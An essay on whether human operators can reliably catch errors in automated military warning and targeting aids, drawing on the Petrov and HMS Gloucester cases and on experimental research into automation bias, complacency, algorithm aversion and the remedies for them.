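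A siren sounded, and the word "launch" lit up on a large red screen. In a 2013 interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, Petrov recalled that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". The siren went off again for a second missile, then a third, fourth and fifth, and the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike". His crew checked the hardware and software and found no fault.

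He had two other sources of evidence. Some operators watched pictures from the satellites, taken through a separate set of small telescopes, and told him they saw no missiles. This check was partly independent, because the pictures came from the same satellites but did not pass through the algorithm that had raised the alarm. Accounts differ on how good a check it was. A case study by the London think tank Chatham House says that poor weather prevented visual confirmation. Seeing no missiles would have been strong evidence of a false alarm if the view was clear, but almost none if it was blocked.

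The other source was ground radar, which showed nothing. Petrov later told the Associated Press that this was one reason for his decision, in an interview carried in The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world*. But an intercontinental missile takes 25 to 30 minutes to arrive, and the radars could detect it only once it had risen above their horizon, well into its flight. In the first ten minutes the radar screens would have been blank whether or not missiles were on the way, so blank screens during that time did not change the odds of an attack.

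Petrov telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Many retellings leave out this call. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action", and *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes a risky decision not to alert his superiors. Petrov's own account and Podvig's history agree that he did report. Podvig adds that the computers had already sent the alarm up the chain of command, apparently as far as the General Staff, so Petrov was telling people who already had the alarm that he thought it was false.

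Petrov then waited. He told the BBC that after 23 minutes he realised nothing had happened. He told several interviewers that he had put the odds at 50–50. He was less consistent about his motives. In a 2015 conversation reported in Shuster's *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War* (2017), he said he had not wanted to be responsible for starting a third world war. But he told the Associated Press that he had had no time to think about that and had only to decide how reliable the computer's information was.

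Sunlight had caused the alarm. The satellites' designers had made them view the missile fields from a shallow angle, so that a rising rocket would stand out against black space and the atmosphere would absorb most of the glare from below. Forden and colleagues calculated that the satellite on watch that night, an American missile base in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line. High clouds above the base probably reflected sunlight at the satellite, and the computer counted another launch as each cloud lit up. An official commission reportedly concluded that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. The next year the Soviet Union began keeping a backup satellite in a different position, so that at least one of the two views would be free of reflections.

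It is doubtful that Petrov prevented a war. Podvig judges that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely, because Soviet forces did not plan to launch on a warning alone. At most, the leadership would have issued a preliminary command, which connects the system that transmits launch orders, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig also finds no evidence that anyone higher up was ready to treat the alarm as real. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki (2025) in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. He still admires Petrov for contradicting a computer that the Soviet military was very proud of. Petrov himself did not know what would happen if he confirmed the alarm.

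### Petrov's hunch and Petrov's reasons

Most of the reasons Petrov gave were explicit ones that another person could have checked, although Korducki writes that he "trusted his instincts" and Chatham House writes that he trusted his "gut feeling".

| Ground | Hunch or reason | What it was worth |
|---|---|---|
| Five missiles, all from one base, are too few for a first strike | Reason | A great deal, though a small opening strike was possible |
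| An attack out of the blue was unlikely | Mostly reason | A great deal, though less in a tense year |
| The system was new and had given false alarms before | Reason | A great deal |
| Operators saw no missiles in the satellite pictures | Reason | Much if the view was clear, little if not |
| Ground radar showed nothing | Reason | Almost nothing so soon after launch |
| The alert looked too perfect | Closest to a hunch | Unknown |

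The last of these is the most interesting. Petrov told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and that he was "not quite sure it was possible, under those circumstances". He was an engineer, had helped to install the system and, according to Chatham House, had spent several weeks debugging its main computer. His suspicion could have been valuable expert intuition, a feel for how the machine behaved when it was working properly, or it could have been a reason he had only half worked out. Either way, it concerned the computer, which he knew well, rather than nuclear attacks, which nobody had ever seen.

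Suppose that the chance of an American nuclear attack in 1983 was as high as 5%, and that one such attack in a hundred would have appeared at first as five missiles from a single base. Suppose also that the new system gave one false alarm of this sort a year. There would then be 2,000 false five-missile alarms for every genuine one, and *e* would be above 99.9%. By the formula, Petrov would have been right to call the alert false even without a hunch.

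Those assumptions may be too optimistic. An attacker might open with a few missiles to blind the enemy's radars. Forden and colleagues point out that when Russian radars picked up a Norwegian research rocket in 1995, its path looked like that of a single American missile sent for this purpose. The satellites might also have detected only part of a larger attack. Suppose that one attack in five would have looked like this, and that such false alarms came only once in ten years. There would then be ten false alarms for every real one, and *e* would be about 91%. A hunch is useful in this case, because with *h* at 0.6 and *f* at 0.1, it raises the chance that the alarm is false to about 98% and cuts the chance of a real attack from 9% to less than 2%.

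Petrov's figure of 50–50 is far more pessimistic than either calculation. He may have given too much weight to the display's "highest" reliability and too little to the rarity of nuclear attacks, as people often do. Or he may only have meant that he was unsure. But if he thought the odds were even, he based his decision on something besides the probabilities, such as his view of which mistake would be worse.

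His strongest argument did not require a human, since a programmer could have written a rule that flags any attack of fewer than, say, fifty missiles as doubtful. Chatham House accepts that the number of missiles could go into an algorithm, but argues that programmers cannot anticipate every situation. That is a fair argument for keeping a person who can reason about an unforeseen alert, but a weaker one for trusting that person's feelings.

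Petrov believed that another officer would have raised the alarm, because his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey orders and he alone had a civilian education. An incident that Podvig describes from the mid-1970s counts against this. A technical fault sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces, and staff at all but one recognised it as a mistake and did not obey. The order may have been easier to recognise as false than five launches on a satellite display, but these were ordinary officers, and their response suggests that scepticism about machines was common in the Soviet forces. Operators knew that their equipment was unreliable and had learned to expect errors.

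### HMS *Gloucester*, February 1991

Michael Riley's case comes closer to pure intuition. Gary Klein tells it in his 1998 book *Sources of Power*. Near the end of the Gulf War, Riley ran air defence aboard the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester*. The ship was about 20 miles off Kuwait, in a group that included the American battleship *Missouri*. At about five in the morning on 25 February, a contact appeared on his radar, heading from the coast towards the ships.

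The contact could have been a Silkworm, an Iraqi anti-ship missile as big as a small aircraft, or an American A-6 bomber returning to its carrier. A-6s had been flying back along that route at about the same speed, and they made the same sort of mark on the screen. Their pilots often kept their IFF equipment switched off, so Riley could infer very little from the contact's failure to answer.

A Silkworm covers about ten miles a minute, so Riley had two minutes at most, and his own missiles needed part of that time to reach the target. The naval-history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island reprints an Associated Press report in which a Royal Navy officer said *Gloucester* fired two Sea Dart missiles less than 50 seconds after its radar detected the threat. One of them destroyed the Silkworm. It was the first time a ship had shot down a missile with another missile in combat at sea. Riley waited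 hours before he knew for certain that he had not killed an American crew.

He had felt almost at once that the contact was a missile, but he could not convincingly explain why. He thought it had been accelerating as it left the coast, but analysts who studied the radar recordings found that its speed had been steady and saw nothing in the track to distinguish it from an A-6.

The real difference was altitude. The Silkworm flew at about 1,000 feet, while the bombers usually came back at 2,000 to 3,000 feet. Riley's main search radar did not measure height. A second radar could, but its operator first entered the wrong track number, and the reading arrived about 44 seconds after the contact had appeared. The reading may have helped Riley decide to fire, but it came much too late to have caused the feeling.

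Klein argues that Riley had picked up the altitude indirectly. Echoes from the land hid anything flying near the coast. A bomber at 3,000 feet emerged from this clutter soon after crossing the shoreline, but the lower missile stayed hidden until it was farther out to sea. Riley had watched many bombers come home and was used to seeing them appear close to the shore. A contact that first appeared farther out than usual would have seemed to be moving fast, which could explain the acceleration he thought he saw.

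The explanation fits the facts and resembles the findings on firefighters and nurses. But Klein worked it out when he already knew that the contact was a missile. A navy could test it by showing other experienced officers recordings of low and high tracks, without the height data, and asking them which were missiles. Without such a test, luck remains a possible explanation.

In Klein's account, Riley overrode a presumption that a contact on that route was a friendly bomber, not a recommendation from a machine. *Gloucester*'s equipment showed him a track and, eventually, its height, but did not advise him whether to fire. His case bears on whether an officer can identify a target by feel, but it is only indirect evidence that an officer could tell when software had misidentified one.

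The formula can still show how accurate his feeling had to be if *e* now stands for the share of contacts on that route that were missiles. Suppose it was one in 100 that morning. An officer with the illustrative hunch, where *h* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.1, would have fired at more than 16 American aircraft for every missile he fired at. To be 90% sure, Riley needed a feeling that arose for almost every missile and for no more than one returning bomber in 1,000.

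He could not have known that his feeling was so selective. Even if he had watched 200 bombers return without once feeling alarmed, his false-hunch rate could still have been as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, only 38% of his alarms would have been correct, even if he would have felt alarmed at 90% of missiles.

Firing might have been defensible even so. With a 38% chance that the target was a missile, firing is the better choice if letting a missile through would be more than about 1.65 times as bad as losing a bomber, and a Silkworm could have killed far more than the two men in an A-6. Riley could therefore have been right to fire even if his certainty was unjustified.

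### Why two successes cannot show reliability

Keating suggests that when people call for a "human in the loop" on nuclear weapons, they have someone like Petrov in mind. But to find out whether hunches are reliable, a researcher would need *h* and *f*, which requires counting four things: hunches when the machine was wrong, hunches when it was right, errors that nobody had a hunch about, and correct recommendations that nobody doubted. Petrov's and Riley's stories are two examples of the first, if we treat Riley's presumption like a machine's recommendation, but they don't tell us how many such hunches there were.

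Hunches no better than chance would also produce heroes. If officers had hunches against one recommendation in ten at random and acted on them, then over 10,000 recommendations from the software that is right 95% of the time, they would reject 50 wrong ones and 950 right ones. The officers behind the 50 correct rejections could honestly describe a feeling that something was off, and an interviewer who spoke only to them would be impressed.

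The other outcomes are harder to find in the record. An officer who doubts a correct warning, checks it and then accepts it loses a few seconds, and nobody writes that down. One who ignores a hunch may keep quiet about it afterwards, especially if the hunch was right. If an officer acts on a mistaken hunch and people die, the inquiry is likely to look for a breach of procedure. The case will be remembered as human error, and few people will count it as an example of intuition, as they do Petrov's. Interviews like Klein's add to the imbalance because they collect the stories that experts remember and are willing to tell.

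Even Petrov's case nearly stayed unknown. The Soviet authorities kept it secret, and Petrov said nothing about it for ten years. The public learned of it when his former commander, General Yury Votintsev, described it after the Soviet Union collapsed. Podvig notes that there are almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents and that most of what is known comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Petrov told the BBC that he was officially reprimanded for mistakes in the logbook, so his hunch may have been poorly recorded even on the night.

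Most of the other known false alarms ended without a famous hunch. In November 1979, someone at an American command centre loaded a training tape simulating a massive Soviet attack. According to Forden and colleagues, leaders discovered the mistake by looking at the raw satellite data, which the tape had not affected. In January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar station ran a training programme without telling his superiors, and computers issued a warning of an attack from China. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact, according to Podvig. Both alarms ended at a higher level of command.

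More recent cases can be just as hard to count. Keating discusses a CNN report from September 2026 that US forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly concluded that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone found the error. CNN did not explain how it was found. A colleague may have had a bad feeling about the conclusion, or a routine check may have turned up the mistake, and only the first would count as a successful hunch.

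Nuclear cases have a further bias, because a bad enough mistake could have killed the people who would have studied it. General George Butler, who took over the US Strategic Air Command in 1991, attributed the world's escape from nuclear war to "some combination of skill, luck and divine intervention", as quoted by Russia Matters. Petrov was modest about his part, saying in 2004, "I was in the right place at the right moment."

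### One correct veto against many needless ones

Defenders of the human veto can accept all of this and still argue that, for nuclear weapons, they don't have to show that officers' hunches are usually right, because one correct veto that prevents a nuclear war outweighs a great many needless ones. The threshold for a justified veto supports them. If launching on a false alarm is 1,000 times as bad as failing to respond at once to a real attack, a veto is justified whenever the chance of a false alarm is above about 0.1%.

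At that ratio, however, the officer should veto almost every alarm, with or without a hunch. So the argument supports a rule against launching on a warning alone, which would protect against false alarms even when a less sceptical officer is on duty. The Soviet Union had a similar policy in 1983, since its forces planned to wait for explosions. A person's judgment is most useful when the chance of a false alarm is close enough to the threshold for a hunch to change the decision.

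Needless vetoes also do harm if an attack is real, because leaders lose minutes in which they could move to safety, send orders or launch missiles that are about to be destroyed. How much this matters depends on the country's plans. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document that Podvig cites, only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A force built to retaliate after a first strike could tolerate a few minutes' delay, but a country that relied on firing its missiles before the enemy's arrived might lose most of its ability to retaliate. And if an enemy learned that the officers on watch routinely dismissed alarms, it might start to think that a surprise attack could work.

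The nuclear argument does not apply to a warship's crew. Rejecting nuclear warnings has done no harm in the more than forty years since the Petrov incident, because no attack has come. A destroyer in a shooting war may face real missiles several times in a month, so an officer who rejects one correct warning in ten will soon dismiss a real attack.

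## Why people accept a wrong recommendation

A crew can also lose its ship, or shoot down an airliner, because nobody doubts the machine. The earlier calculation assumed that the officer would have a hunch in 60% of the cases where the software was wrong, but she can do that only if she still looks at the evidence herself. In experiments since the early 1990s, pilots, doctors and students with an automated aid have often stopped checking the evidence, and some have followed the aid even after seeing evidence that it was wrong.

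### What counts as automation bias

Automation bias, or undue reliance on automated advice, can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when an officer fires at an airliner that the software has labelled hostile. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when the officer does not notice a missile on the radar because the software did not flag it.

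Someone who follows an accurate machine will make both kinds of error even without being biased. Suppose the software labels 95% of tracks correctly and the officer, working alone, would label 85% correctly. If she has nothing else to go on, her best policy is to accept every label. Over 1,000 tracks, she will be wrong 50 times instead of 150. An inquiry into those 50 cases would find that she never questioned the machine, but questioning it would have made her overall record worse.

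Suppose that a height reading, which takes two seconds to check, would have exposed 40 of the 50 errors. If she had the time and did not look, she relied on the software more than the evidence justified. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) makes this condition part of the definition of automation bias. The person must have had access to evidence against the advice that someone trained for the job could recognise as such without unreasonable effort. The definition also excludes errors caused by an impossible workload. On this view, a wrong acceptance by an officer who had no time to check anything is a failure of staffing or design, and calling it automation bias wrongly blames the officer.

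Complacency means monitoring too little. Researchers usually measure it by comparing how many malfunctions people detect when a machine does the job with how many they detect when they do it by hand. An officer who has not glanced at the raw radar picture for ten minutes may be complacent even if every label in that time was right. An officer who checks a track's height, sees that it does not fit the label, and fires anyway is biased but not complacent. Light monitoring can be sensible. If the software mislabels one track in 1,000 and each check takes ten seconds, an officer will spend nearly three hours checking for every error she finds, and she may have better uses for the time.

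Romeo and Conti (2025) treat the two terms as interchangeable in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants. The terms overlap in practice, but the difference affects the choice of remedy. Making the height reading easier to find may help an officer who never looks at it, but not one who looks and then defers to the label. Jovchevski and colleagues call these two cases weak and strong automation bias.

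To show that people are biased, an experimenter needs to know how they perform on the same cases without the advice, and must give them access to evidence against the wrong advice. Recording what they looked at helps distinguish people who didn't check the evidence from those who saw it but discounted it. The experimenter also has to score the cases in which the advice was right, because otherwise a person who rejected all advice would look ideal.

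Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without an AI's help. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the experts gave up their own assessment for a contradictory recommendation. The switch improved 29 estimates but replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in the other 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38, about 7% of the 560, as strong automation bias.

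Jovchevski and colleagues argue that calibrated trust depends on how well an expert's reliance on a system matches its real performance, so being unsure of her own estimate does not by itself justify deferring to a system that is usually accurate. But by that standard, the 38 harmful switches must be judged together with the 29 helpful ones, because a sensible policy of deferring would produce some of each. The switches did more harm than good overall, but chance alone could easily produce a split of 38 to 29.

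A trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues provides better evidence. Among players who had judged that a partner was very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. These players had formed a view from the partner's record and set it aside because the contrary advice supposedly came from an AI.

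### The founding experiments

Early experiments used simple devices but set the pattern for later research. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) put flight crews through a simulated engine shutdown with either a paper checklist or one of two electronic ones. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it. Three quarters of the pilots with the automated checklist complied, while a quarter of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. The effect of the automation is the 50-point difference between the groups rather than the famous 75% figure, since some pilots would have shut down the wrong engine anyway. Mosier, Palmer and Degani concluded that more automatic procedures discourage crews from gathering information.

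Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known laboratory experiment on the subject in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report on it for NASA, describes how 80 students completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target, pressed a button as they passed points on a map, and watched a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could make mistakes but said the gauges and map were always accurate.

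The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

Students who had the aid still did better, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it. But the aid was right about 88 events, so a student who always obeyed it would have scored 88, less than one event below the average for students who had it. Those students had perfectly accurate instruments to check the aid against, yet they caught only between five and six of its 12 errors and responded wrongly to nearly as many of the events where it was right.

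Findings from students may not apply to officers, and Kahn's West Point cadets were less prone to automation bias than members of the public. But professional pilots made the same errors in a simulator study that Mosier, Skitka and Heers published in 1998. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the more experienced pilots were more likely to make omission errors.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, worked on decision aids for retargeting Tomahawk cruise missiles, which an operator can redirect in flight when a more urgent target appears. In a 2004 paper that also discussed the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003, she wrote that automation bias occurs when a decision maker "disregards or does not search for contradictory information" because a computer's solution seems correct. She advised against high levels of automation for this kind of work because the situation changes quickly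 and no aid is perfectly reliable.

### How people come to rely on the machine

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought this research together in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and argued that complacency and automation bias both involve attention. A person who trusts a machine gives less attention to the evidence behind its output. Usually the machine is right and nothing bad happens, so she has a reason to give the evidence even less attention next time.

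People may accept a recommendation instead of looking for information themselves because checking takes effort. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs in a simulator with software that warned of dangerous prescriptions. Correct warnings greatly reduced their errors. But compared with having no software, incorrect advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% in the simpler cases, according to Jovchevski and colleagues. When the software was wrong, fewer students looked up the relevant drug references than when they had no software, and those who spent less time on the references made more mistakes.

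Relying on a machine also lets a person turn to other work. A ship's officer who trusts the labels can spend more time on the radio or on planning the next manoeuvre, which is often reasonable. But divided attention only partly explains why people accept wrong recommendations. In Skitka's experiment, the students with the aid did no better at the joystick task, so they did not obviously spend the attention they saved on it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that interruptions and more complex cases made no difference to automation bias, and other researchers have found the bias in people with only one task, such as reading a scan. Giving the officer fewer duties might help, but she could still fail to check the labels.

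If she does look, the advice may affect how she interprets an ambiguous cue. When the screen labels an aircraft "hostile", she is more likely to think it is slowing down to aim. Medical images offer a good test of this effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, compared with 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced ones. Some of each gap may reflect help from correct suggestions, because the comparison is not with unaided readings. Even so, when the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the mammograms, a kind of image they interpret every day.

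The effect can extend to memory. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions afterwards were likely to remember expected cues that had not been there. An officer who fired because a system had mislabelled an aircraft might therefore honestly tell an inquiry that she had seen it descending when it had not been.

People may accept a recommendation more readily when it fits what they already believe. Romeo and Conti discuss three studies that found no general automation bias. In one, people making decisions about teachers' jobs were more likely to follow an algorithm's advice when it agreed with their stereotypes. Similarly, an officer who already expects an attack may accept the label "hostile" too easily but check the label "friendly" carefully.

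Parasuraman and Manzey also suggested that people may share responsibility with a machine as they do with colleagues, and so make less effort themselves, though there is less direct evidence for this. The way institutions assign blame can also encourage people to follow software they distrust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not think software for predicting reoffending was very reliable, but preferred to use it because it reduced their professional risk. An officer who expects an inquiry to forgive her for following the software, but not for overriding it, has the same incentive and may follow it even when she has noticed the error.

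It is less clear how much of this comes from overestimating the machine. Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both complacency and automation bias to "overtrust in the proper function of an automated system". But when Skitka asked the students how often the aid's instructions had been right, their average answer was about 82%, below the true figure of 94%. They underestimated the aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions. An officer can likewise sincerely tell her instructor that the software makes mistakes without changing how she responds to its labels.

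### Why accurate machines are harder to watch

The evidence suggests that the officer gets worse at spotting errors as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was "constantly highly accurate" than with automation whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues take this to mean that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely, although the review compared steady accuracy with varying accuracy. But military software could easily be steadily accurate for years in peacetime, until an enemy sets out to deceive it.

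This is probably because people learn from experience whether checking is worthwhile. A person finds errors often enough to keep checking a machine that is sometimes poor, but she checks less when the machine is almost always right and she repeatedly finds nothing. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computer simulation of human performance that reproduces both the decline in monitoring and the effect of variable reliability, so ordinary learning may be enough to explain them, even in an officer who is neither lazy nor unusually trusting.

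Better advice can lead to worse decisions. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants whose test scores he knew. Recruiters with a higher-quality AI did worse than those with a lower-quality one. They spent less time on each application, followed the AI blindly and did not improve with practice, while the recruiters with the weaker AI stayed alert and got better at using it. A recruiter in an experiment has much less at stake than an officer whose ship may be under attack, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But much of an officer's watch is also quiet and repetitive, and she forms her habits during those hours.

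This undermines the first premise of the safeguard argument, that the person notices when something is wrong. The earlier calculation kept *h*, the share of errors that give the officer a hunch, at 60% while the software improved from 95% to 99% accuracy. Suppose instead that she questions the better software's recommendations half as often, whether they are right or wrong, so *h* falls to 30% and *f*, the share of correct recommendations that give her a hunch, falls from 10% to 5%. About 6% of her hunches are still right, but she has a hunch about only three of the ten errors in 1,000 recommendations, instead of six.

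The navy should probably still install the better software. The officer would miss seven of its errors, compared with 20 of the older software's 50. But the navy should not use her 40% miss rate on the old software to predict how many of the new software's errors she will miss. That would suggest that only 0.4% of the new software's recommendations will be wrong and go unnoticed. In this example the true figure is 0.7%, and it would be higher if she relaxed further.

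### Warnings, accountability and a second person

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the machine makes mistakes. In *Check the box!*, a 2023 study of AI-assisted personnel selection by Kupfer and colleagues, people who were told about possible errors checked the system's recommendations more thoroughly, and Romeo and Conti report that thorough checking improved accuracy. Warnings have also made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions in laboratory classification tasks, though in one experiment people who had the AI and a warning still made more errors than people without the AI.

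Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias is therefore too sweeping, but the remaining omission errors are a problem on a warship, where a trained officer may think twice about a hostile label and still overlook a missile that has no label. Omission errors may be harder to train away because nothing happens on the screen to remind her of the training.

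A briefing before the watch takes no time during the engagement, but the checking it encourages does. The briefing also doesn't help the operator choose which of a dozen labels to check. If she has 30 seconds and each check takes ten, she can check three at most, and fewer if she also needs time to fire.

Holding people accountable has worked in some experiments but not others. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Kupfer and colleagues found that stressing responsibility did not make people check more. Professionals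 may already feel so responsible that being held accountable adds little, especially officers whose own lives depend on the decision.

Adding a second person, an obvious military solution, did not help in a study by Skitka and colleagues. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Both crew members could see the same aid and instruments. A second officer might contribute more if she worked from different evidence and could not see the software's label, but the two would then need time to compare their conclusions.

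### Practice with failures

Experiencing a machine's errors seems to be more useful than hearing about them. *Check the box!* cites earlier experiments in which people who had met system errors during training later checked more and showed less automation bias. This is another reason for naval crews to replay recorded tracks that the software mislabelled, since doing so may also keep officers checking its output.

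Whether people first see a machine perform well or badly affects how they judge it later. Romeo and Conti describe a study by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. An instructor who opens a course with the software's worst failures may therefore lead officers to reject too many of its recommendations. Trust also tends to carry over from one AI system to another, so officers may need some practice with failures after every major update, before they stop checking the new version because the old one worked well.

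Crews can do this training ashore or on quiet watches, so it doesn't interfere with an engagement. Another method is to hand the task back to the operator intermittently. Researchers have found that this helps prevent complacency, but while the officer identifies tracks by hand, the ship goes without software that may be better at it. She could take over for part of a routine watch far from any threat, when a slower identification would do little harm.

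### Judging first, and showing the machine's confidence

A person who has to decide before seeing the advice has to look at the evidence first. Buçinca and colleagues, whose experiment Romeo and Conti describe, tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. People had to ask for the suggestion, wait for it, or make a first decision and then revise it. These people followed significantly fewer wrong suggestions than people who only saw an explanation or a statement of the AI's uncertainty, and they did about as well when the AI was right. They also liked these methods less because they took more work.

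The results in medicine are less consistent. Cabitza and colleagues found that doctors who saw an AI's advice before judging were more accurate, but were also misled more when the advice was wrong. Doctors who judged first sometimes clung to their own view when the AI disagreed, and came to trust it too much when it agreed. The pathologists in Rosbach's study had made independent assessments, yet still abandoned 38 correct ones.

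In an engagement, judging first also takes longer than the other remedies, since the officer has to identify the track herself before the software can help. Aboard HMS *Gloucester*, Riley waited about 44 seconds for the height reading alone. A quick guess of "hostile", "friendly" or "unsure" might take only a few seconds, but it could be too shallow to keep the software's label from swaying her. The method suits a targeting headquarters better, where an analyst may have an hour. A log of judgments made before the advice appeared would also help the headquarters find out how often its analysts' doubts were right.

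Showing the machine's confidence takes much less time. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias tends to be worse when people aren't told how confident the machine is in each case. This suggests that a confidence score beside each label could help the officer choose which labels to check. But in Buçinca's experiment, a statement of uncertainty did less to prevent wrong acceptances than making people think first, and Romeo and Conti report another study in which feedback meant to calibrate people's trust did not help.

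Explanations have done no better on the whole, and they take longer to read. In one study that Romeo and Conti describe, radiologists saw maps highlighting the parts of a mammogram that had influenced the AI. The maps improved their accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Other studies found that explanations made people trust wrong advice more, or were so complex that people struggled to process them.

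A confidence score also depends on the quality of the data behind it. If someone has jammed the radar or the flight schedule is out of date, the software may give a wrong answer a high score. Petrov's display rated the reliability of the false alert as "highest", so an officer who checked only the low-confidence alerts would have accepted it.

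## When people reject machine advice, and whether they are right to

Petrov's distrust of his equipment served him well because the equipment was unreliable, but the same distrust does harm when the machine is better than the person using it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency in their 2015 paper *Algorithm Aversion*. They offered people a bonus for accuracy and had them choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, on questions such as how well business students would do. People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

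In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report that people generally gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. But US national security professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. A ship's officer has more in common with those professionals than with the lay people, so experience could make her more willing to override the software without making her better at judging when to do so.

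### How one officer can accept too much and reject too much

The same officer can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. An officer who expects an attack, and so accepts "hostile" too easily and doubts "friendly", will follow the software when it mislabels an airliner and reject it when it correctly clears one. Kahn and colleagues reason that a person with a lot of one bias must have little of the other. That would follow if each person applied a single level of trust to every recommendation, but an officer's trust can depend on the wrong things, such as whether the recommendation matches what the officer expects.

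An officer using the software that is right about 950 tracks in 1,000 might accept 40 of its 50 wrong labels and reject 95 of its 950 correct ones. Investigators who looked only at the 40 wrong labels she accepted would conclude that she trusted the machine too much, while investigators who looked only at her 105 overrides, 95 of them wrong, would conclude that she trusted it too little.

Making her more sceptical would not necessarily help. If she rejected another 100 labels at random, about five would be wrong and 95 right. She would override the machine twice as often but be no better at choosing when to do it. To measure how well she chooses, a researcher has to score her responses to both wrong and correct advice, which most of the military research does not do.

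### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

The largest experiment on a military task is reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which *International Studies Quarterly* published in 2024. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Japan, Sweden, Russia and China. The samples represented the adult population, except in Russia and China, where they represented only city dwellers.

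Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with no time limit, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. In most rounds, a "team member" then offered an identification, and participants could keep their first answer or switch. The team member was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training. The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right.

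People who received advice switched 23% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn also scored everyone on their background in AI, a mixture of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The chance of switching after AI advice rose from 20% for people with the least background to 25% for people with a little more, then fell to 16% for people with the most. They interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. They think people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

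The curve is weaker evidence for that account than it looks, because it counts all switches together, whether the person dropped a correct answer or corrected a wrong one. It is hard to see why a switching rate of 20% should be a sign of aversion among beginners if 16% is a sign of good judgment among the well informed. The curve is also based on few well-informed people. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, and three quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest score was 0.86.

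A chart in the appendix gives more direct evidence about judgment. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that replaced a wrong answer with a right one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. So within this group, people who knew more about AI tended to choose better moments to follow it. The measure still leaves out everyone who ignored correct advice.

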